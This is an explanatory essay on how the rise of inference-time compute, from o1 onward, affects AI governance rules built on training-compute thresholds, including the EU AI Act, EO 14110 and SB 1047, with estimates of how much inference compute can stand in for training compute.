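# What the Shift to Inference-Time Compute Meant for AI Governance

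## What changed in September 2024, and what did AI rules rest on until then?

Training compute is the computing power used to make an AI model, and inference compute is the computing power the finished model uses to answer requests. From about 2020 to 2024, AI companies improved their models mainly by spending more on training, and the first laws aimed at the most powerful models used training compute to decide which models to cover. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and gets more answers right when it reasons for longer. Companies could now improve a model's performance considerably after training had ended by using more inference compute.

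This was awkward for AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use AI. Some writers concluded that the change undermined rules tied to training. Others thought it might make AI easier to oversee, because a capability that needs a lot of hardware for each use is hard to hide. Judging either claim requires knowing how developers build a model, how they count compute, and what regulators hoped to learn from the count.

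### How developers build a model and count its compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input text into output text. In pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next token better. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The developer then deploys the model by putting it on its servers, and users send it prompts. Running the model on a prompt is called inference.

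Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The count is a total for a whole job, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled.

The usual way to estimate that total goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who worked it out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a model with N parameters processes one token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2N FLOP. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. A training token therefore costs 2N + 4N = 6N. For D training tokens:

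training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × tokens generated

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) still used the same training formula four years later.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token the model then generates takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13, about one part in 90 billion of the training run. If the model first reasons for 20,000 tokens, the reasoning takes 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP, forty times as much as the answer but still a tiny fraction of the training compute.

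Across all users, however, total inference compute matches training compute once the model has generated three times as many tokens as it trained on, or 45 trillion tokens in this case. At 100 million answers a day, that would take about 900 days with short answers and a little over three weeks with long ones.

The 2N figure is slightly too low for long reasoning because it leaves out the computation needed to look back over earlier text, which grows with the length of that text. The omission hardly matters for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used. By their fuller formula, in a model whose layers are 8,192 numbers wide, the missing term would add about a fifth to the compute needed for the 20,000th token.

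One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. The training run above would need about 33,000 of these chips for a week, and more in practice, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* covers both methods and the problems that complex model designs cause for each.

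### Why regulators chose training compute

The case for training compute begins with scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falls along a smooth curve as training compute rises. When data and model size grow along with compute, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). The pattern was regular enough to extrapolate, and lower loss tended to go with better performance on real tasks.

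Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford when they wrote, added practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. A developer that cuts compute to avoid a rule generally has to accept a weaker model. High training compute is also a sign of a rich company. Heim and Koessler estimated hardware costs of about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 run, excluding staff and experiments and assuming a rental price they called rather optimistic. A university lab or a small startup would rarely come near either threshold.

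Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) had made a broader argument that February in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, a few companies control the key steps in making them, and a large cluster of them uses a lot of electricity. A government that wants to monitor AI developers, or stop some of what they do, can therefore track and control chips more easily than files.

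Heim and Koessler acknowledged that training compute does not measure danger. Compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They called it a "very crude proxy" and wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter. Crossing the threshold would bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to test it. The test results would then determine which safeguards it needed. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, had argued the same year that compute was a poor guide to risk and that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accepted some of the difficulties but thought Hooker had overlooked how limited the thresholds' role was.

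Experts and lawmakers disagreed about which compute a first filter should count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute and nobody had scaling laws for it. The highest figure they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. Yet they cited estimates that post-training improvements could raise a model's capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. So even before o1, counting only pre-training missed a large source of capability, and Heim and Koessler relied on later testing to catch it. They foresaw that pre-training might one day matter less to a model's final capabilities, but they expected any such shift to be gradual.

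### The three thresholds of 2023 and 2024

The United States set the first threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published on 1 November 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their tests for dangerous uses. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

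These numbers were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower but allowed more exceptions. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began a year later.

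The Commission can depart from the presumption in either direction. *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the test, or once the provider knows that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use, and it can change the threshold itself.

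Two of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its front, give the reasoning. Recital 111, from the European Commission, describes training compute as one of several approximations of capability. Unlike Heim and Koessler's count, it includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The reasoning in Recital 112 is that companies allocate compute so far ahead that they know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

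California nearly added a third threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which passed at the end of August, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost $70 million, so a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 to reach the bill's cost threshold.

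The bill's threshold would also have triggered duties before training began. The developer of a covered model would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, seventeen days after the o1 announcement. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected to using cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. A law that covered only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention o1 or inference, and his complaint that size is a poor stand-in for danger predated o1. The new model added a specific way for a model to perform better than its training compute would suggest.

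### The o1 announcement

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose with "train-time compute" in the first chart and with "test-time compute", another name for inference compute, in the second. The train-time compute was used for reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, so neither chart was about pre-training, the stage most people had in mind when they talked about scaling.

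Both charts used a logarithmic scale for compute, so a steady climb in accuracy means that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. Whether the extra inference compute is worthwhile depends on how much training compute it replaces. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cited work in which multiplying inference compute by ten often had the same effect as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten.

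Test scores rose with the extra compute. On the 2024 AIME math exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model until then, solved 12% of the problems on average (the appendix to the announcement has 9.3%). With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised that to 83%, a gain of nine points for 64 times the compute. Using a separate scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

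Programming followed the same pattern. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under contest rules, with 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold-medal line. Someone searching for a flaw in a piece of software, unlike a contestant, might get that many tries.

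The gains were uneven. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which earlier models already did well, o1 scored 90.8% against GPT-4o's 88.0%. Human raters did not prefer o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, on some ordinary writing tasks. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training behind these results, as Friedland (2024) pointed out a week later. Outsiders could see that the reinforcement learning was large in scale but could not tell how many FLOP it added to the total that regulators meant to count.

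### The reports of November 2024

Two months after o1, reporters began to hear that the older method was running into trouble. Palazzolo broke the story for The Information, a technology news site, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and it did not reliably beat its predecessor at programming. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a round-up of the reports, included the more encouraging detail that anonymous staff said Orion had matched GPT-4 after only a quarter of its training.

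Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that several leading labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to outdo GPT-4. The labs had used up the easily available text, and power shortages had held up training runs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told them that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. By then he was running a rival company that was working on an alternative. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game, though, so the figure is weak evidence about language models.

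Most of these reports relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. They also did not show that the scaling laws had failed. With an exponent of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by at most about 11%, and a company could reasonably consider that a poor return on a very expensive run. Ord read the reports in roughly this way. The laws might still hold for anyone with enough good data, but the labs seemed to be short of it. Ord thought growth in pre-training compute, which was about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, had slowed, but he could not tell whether it had stopped.

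The timing was bad for regulators because the Executive Order and the AI Act were both based on the assumption that the most capable models would be the ones with the largest training runs. Within ten weeks, OpenAI had demonstrated another way to make models more capable, and the press was reporting that larger training runs were producing smaller gains than before.

### The first analyses

Policy writers started work on the consequences almost at once. Some of the main early pieces were:

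- **September 2024:** Friedland, in the newsletter of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on o1 and the future pattern of spending on AI.
- **Autumn 2024:** Lennart Heim, the co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds*, on o1 and AI governance.
- **January 2025:** Ryan Kidd, on what inference scaling meant for AI safety.
- **February 2025:** Ord, on training-compute thresholds, stolen and open weights, the cost of the first human-level systems, data centres, and the use of inference inside the labs.

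## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

How much a training-compute threshold misses depends on how far extra inference can replace a larger training run. A developer could stay under a threshold cheaply if a model that reasoned for ten times as long could match one trained with ten times the compute, but few would bother if the model had to reason for a million times as long. Researchers began estimating this exchange rate on board games more than three years before o1.

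### Estimates from before o1

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero has a network play against itself and search through possible continuations before each move. Jones took networks saved at different stages of training, let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move on a 9×9 board, and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. A network trained with ten times the compute needed about one-fifteenth of the search to play as well. Equivalently, a network that searched ten times as much needed roughly one-seventh of the training compute.

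The result surprised Jones, because inference had seemed to take so much less compute than training. The likely explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Extra search could replace only so much training, though, because each network's strength levelled off as its search grew.

In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, of the research group Epoch AI, gathered evidence on several techniques, most of them for language models. They estimated how far each technique could swap one kind of compute for the other, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures:

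| Technique | Maximum span in training compute | Maximum span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 orders | 0.7 orders |
| Searching ahead in games | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained model) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Many attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |
| Many attempts, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | no figure | no figure |

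Their rule of thumb was that a technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Beyond the range in the table, extra compute of either kind helps little. Chain of thought, the technique behind o1, is the only one they had no number for.

### Ord's rule of thumb

Early in 2025 Ord condensed this work into a formula:

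effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Inference here means inference compute per task. Under the formula, a tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to about a fivefold increase in pre-training compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. This is within the three-to-tenfold range that Ord took from the earlier studies.

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Its owner uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute on an important task. This increase of four orders of magnitude is equivalent to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, so the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26. He rounds this to 10^27.

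The answer is very sensitive to the 0.7 multiplier. The same model reaches 10^26 with a multiplier of 0.5, the bottom of Ord's range, and 10^28 with a multiplier of 1, the top. That is a 100-fold difference, about the same as the gap between one generation of GPT models and the next, according to Ord in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimated that two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute can usually replace about two orders of magnitude of training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, they estimated that five to six extra orders can replace three to four. They needed a conversion rate because they wanted regulators to count inference compute toward the thresholds.

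Their rates are close to Ord's, roughly 0.8 for most tasks and 0.6 to 0.7 for mathematics and coding, but they include a limit that his formula lacks. By their figures, the 10^24 model would do no better on most tasks than a model trained with about 10^26, however long it ran. Ord did warn in the text that many techniques plateau, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the inference compute might waste most of it.

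The two estimates also agree less well than their numbers suggest, because they start from different baselines. Ord counts up from the amount of inference a model normally uses. Pistillo and Villalobos count up from a "compute-optimal" level, which they put at about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Such a model would have about 90 billion parameters if its developer used the common recipe of 20 training tokens per parameter. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it would need 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate a single token. Taken literally, their baseline is almost three orders of magnitude below a plain 500-token answer, and on most tasks the saving would be used up before the model had done any long reasoning.

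### Why a reliable checker matters

The longest span in Villalobos and Atkinson's table belongs to tasks whose answers are cheap to check. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested how much a model gains there from sheer repetition, with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

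1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance within 100 attempts, and near certainty within 1,000.

Giving models more attempts at each problem greatly increased the share they solved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. With just five attempts, the DeepSeek model fixed more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one attempt in the same agent software, for less than a third of the price.

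These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, but using the answer requires identifying which attempt was correct. A test suite can do this for software, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Brown and colleagues had neither for ordinary maths word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts and to 98.4% with 10,000. But a majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts. When Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote, or by having another model score the candidates, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

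Automatic checkers have faults too. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. The tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions known to be correct. Accepting wrong answers becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows, since each attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

So inference compute replaces training compute most efficiently in a fairly narrow class of work. That class may well include hacking, because an attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in succeeded, but it doesn't include writing a sound policy brief.

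Repetition also doesn't help a model that has no real chance of success. Brown and colleagues gave the same programming problems to eight Pythia models, which they thought had seen less code in training, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

### Easy questions, hard questions and the number of users

A month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* whether a developer with a fixed total compute budget should train a larger model or run a smaller one for longer. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers. They also trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution, so that the model could search among partial solutions and keep the promising ones. They then tested the model on 500 competition maths problems.

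They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty, according to how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries, and picked the best method for each level. Revising a first answer tended to work better on easy problems, while hard problems more often needed a search over different approaches. Matching the method to the problem gave the same accuracy as picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute.

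The comparison with training came next. The rival was a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once. Since the small model costs much less to train, its owner has compute left over, and the amount available for each question depends on how many questions there are. If the large model is M times the size of the small one, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of tokens in training, the small model can spend

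M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute per question before the totals match. (The 3 appears because a training token costs three times as much as a generated one.) Snell and colleagues tried three values of R. With M = 14, they work out as follows:

- **R = 0.16 (light use):** about 258 times the normal inference compute per question
- **R = 0.79:** about 63 times
- **R = 22 (heavy use):** about 16 times

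With light use, the small model generally beat the large one on easy and medium questions. With heavy use, it kept its advantage only on the easy ones. On the hardest questions, extra inference hardly helped, and the larger model won. The paper concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

The comparison favours the small model in two ways. It leaves out the compute used for the 2,048 tries that graded each question, and it gives the large model no extra inference, although in practice its owner could have run it for longer too.

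The dependence on R means that the exchange rate differs from person to person. Somebody with a single valuable problem can afford an enormous amount of inference on it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't spend that much on each answer, and has a reason to train a small model for longer so that each answer costs less. Epoch AI worked out the cheapest split between training and inference. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference in total, and that ten times as much training compute would let it get the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. It could then spend 10 units on each, cutting its total compute from 101 units to 20. If α orders of magnitude of inference replace β orders of magnitude of training, costs are lowest when α × inference = β × training. At Ord's rate, the cheapest split has total inference compute at about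 70% of training compute.

### Measurements on reasoning models and agents

None of these studies used models trained to reason at length. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) repeated the exercise with benchmark results from newer models. The work came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has a stake in whether such limits work.

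On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude. By that estimate, a tenfold increase in inference would replace 0.71 orders of magnitude of training compute, almost exactly Ord's figure.

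The first number is 14.4 times the second, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4, so the rate is 0.86, close to what Jones found for Hex. Token counts also don't measure compute directly, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the models with more training were also about three times larger, as they would be under the common training recipe, the others needed only four or five times as much inference compute to match them. On this benchmark, inference compute may replace more training compute than Ord assumed. But the numbers are averages over models of different ages and designs, so any exchange rate taken from them is rough.

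The evidence for plateaus is stronger. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models by half-year of release and found that in every group, scores rose with the number of tokens, flattened, and often fell at the largest budgets. On most benchmarks, newer models peaked at larger budgets. Models with more training also scored higher at any given budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that these findings count somewhat against Ord's leap from 10^24 to 10^27. They count less against it where a checker is available, because ordinary benchmark runs are weak evidence of what one model could do with thousands of checked attempts.

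Comparing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b avoids mixing old models with new ones, because OpenAI released both on the same day. The larger model had nine times the training compute. Each model has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and the larger one scored higher on every benchmark at any given number of tokens. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder benchmarks, much as Snell and colleagues had found with PaLM 2 two years earlier.

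Small models still compete best with large ones in mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that with a well-chosen search method a model could beat one 135 times its size on maths problems, up from 23 times in earlier work. Some of the small models were reasoning models, and with the same methods these outscored o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on two sets of maths problems.

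For agents, which work through a task in many steps, repeated attempts bring steeply diminishing returns. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the 250 attempts per issue that Brown and colleagues recorded on SWE-bench Lite, with the agent taking about ten steps in each. The share of issues left unsolved was proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power of −0.12. At that rate, making ten times as many attempts removes about a quarter of the remaining failures, and halving the failures takes about 320 times as many. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, a small Llama model had an exponent of −0.34, so halving the failures took only about eight times as many attempts.

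Those agents started from scratch every time. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) combined parallel attempts with rounds of revision, and the share of issues solved by at least one attempt was still rising at the largest budgets tested. It is hard to say how much of this applies to the agents of late 2026, because the underlying models in both studies date from 2024.

### o3 and the cost of a straight line

The most famous demonstration of inference scaling came on 20 December 2024 and used ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts at each and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%.

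The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer thinking on each one. In the larger run, o3 generated 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Ord compared, in the 80,000 Hours interview, to the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

Ord took the result as a sign that gains from inference compute were plateauing later, because o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But that range covers several models, and the later ones had better training. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Using 172 times as much compute with o3 itself raised the score by 11.8 percentage points. ARC Prize doubted that any amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's score. Even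 at the high setting, o3 failed to solve about 9% of a larger public set of puzzles, including some that people find straightforward.

The cost was also high, although nobody outside OpenAI knew it exactly. Early estimates were about $20 per puzzle for the smaller run and $3,000 for the larger. By April 2025, ARC Prize had raised the lower figure to $200, which implied about $30,000 for the higher one (Ord 2025). In December 2025, ARC Prize recalculated both figures using the price of o3-pro, a later product, and got $26 and $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, and the model it released under that name in April 2025 was different.

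ARC Prize had plotted the scores against cost on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI had plotted o1's scores against compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord argued that many readers had misunderstood such charts. People are used to seeing a logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, where a straight line means exponential progress. On the horizontal axis it means nearly the opposite. A straight line there has the form

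score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

so every further b points multiplies the compute by ten. For o3, b was about 5.3 points. If the line had continued, the next 11.8 points, almost enough to complete the test, would have needed another factor of 172 and cost about $780,000 per puzzle.

Repeated guessing produces the same straight line. With k attempts, a model solves most of the problems on which its chance of success is above 1 in k. If the problems are spread evenly between those it solves one time in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts lets it solve about the same number of additional problems. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derived a similar pattern mathematically for models that reason step by step. Ord therefore thought OpenAI's charts were poor evidence that o1 did better than repeated guessing,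 though he suspected that it did. A steeper line, or one that levelled off at a higher score, would have been more convincing.

Training has the same weakness. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, halving a model's loss takes about a million times the compute. But a developer pays for training once, and somebody pays for inference on every task. At Ord's rate, making up for a tenfold smaller training run takes about 27 times the inference compute per task (10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27). The model with the larger training run would typically have about three times as many parameters and cost three times as much per token, so the smaller model would cost eight or nine times as much per task. Ord put the figure at ten in the 80,000 Hours interview. At that rate, using inference instead of training to get two GPT generations' worth of progress, each needing 100 times the training compute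 of the last, would make every use 10,000 times more expensive, at least until prices fell. Epoch AI expected them to fall quickly.

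## Where did the extra compute go after 2024?

Many early analyses assumed that pre-training had stalled near the scale of GPT-4 and that companies would put their additional chips into inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divided that future into two scenarios. In the first, inference at deployment, pre-trained models stay at about the level of GPT-5 or improve only slowly, and companies get new capabilities by spending more compute on each user's request. In the second, inference during training, a company runs a model at length inside the lab and trains the next model on the results. The output might provide new pre-training text, which would relieve the shortage of good data, or the company might repeat the cycle many times quickly. Ord expected some of each. He separated them because they would affect governance differently, above all in how much outsiders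 could see of the best models.

### How large were the training runs?

Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced by mid-2025, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of them and for Grok 4, a slightly later model from xAI.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | low |
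| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | low |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | low |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | low |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | high |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | low |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | no figure, probably above 10^25 | speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | not graded |

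Only nine of the 33 entries count as high-precision. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models of known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how long they reason, so o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are listed without a figure. Inference scaling thus removed one of the few ways outsiders could estimate training compute.

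The uncertainty is wide enough that GPT-4.5 could fall on either side of the 10^26 FLOP line. Epoch AI estimates that its training compute was three times GPT-4's, which would put it below the line. But according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company was aiming for a tenfold jump and had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the line.

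*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* also used the tenfold figure, and examined whether the larger run had improved performance as much as the scaling laws predicted. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so the differences in their scores mostly reflected compute rather than better technique. GPT-4.5 did about as well as an extrapolation from those models predicted, or better.

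It was a poor product all the same. OpenAI charged 15 times GPT-4o's price for each token that the model read and ten times for each token it wrote. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, thought OpenAI had found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, he told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern of hundredfold jumps in training compute from one GPT generation to the next. It very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for training models to reason had made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a company that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep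 post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, training problems and months while its rivals were catching up. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

The premise of a stall was half right. Grok-3 came 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 22 times its training compute, so growth continued at the earlier rate of fivefold a year. But the largest models weren't the best ones. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, says the first notably larger models that also used all the newer techniques came in late 2025. Its guess is that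 they were Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the labs disclosed in late 2026

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, measured on code they had not seen in training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the results as the first such evidence from a closed lab that pre-training was still improving. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, published his own company's curve. Loss had fallen steadily enough at both companies that Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed using it to set common limits on AI development. Pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later, so the curves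 are evidence about pre-training alone.

Better data and better model designs also lower pretraining loss, so a lower loss is not evidence that companies spent more compute on pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. If the gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute needed for the same result in 2019. However, their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 threshold, and they measured performance on fairly easy tests.

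Anthropic's experience suggests that such savings matter at full scale. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is under a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3, a model from early 2025.

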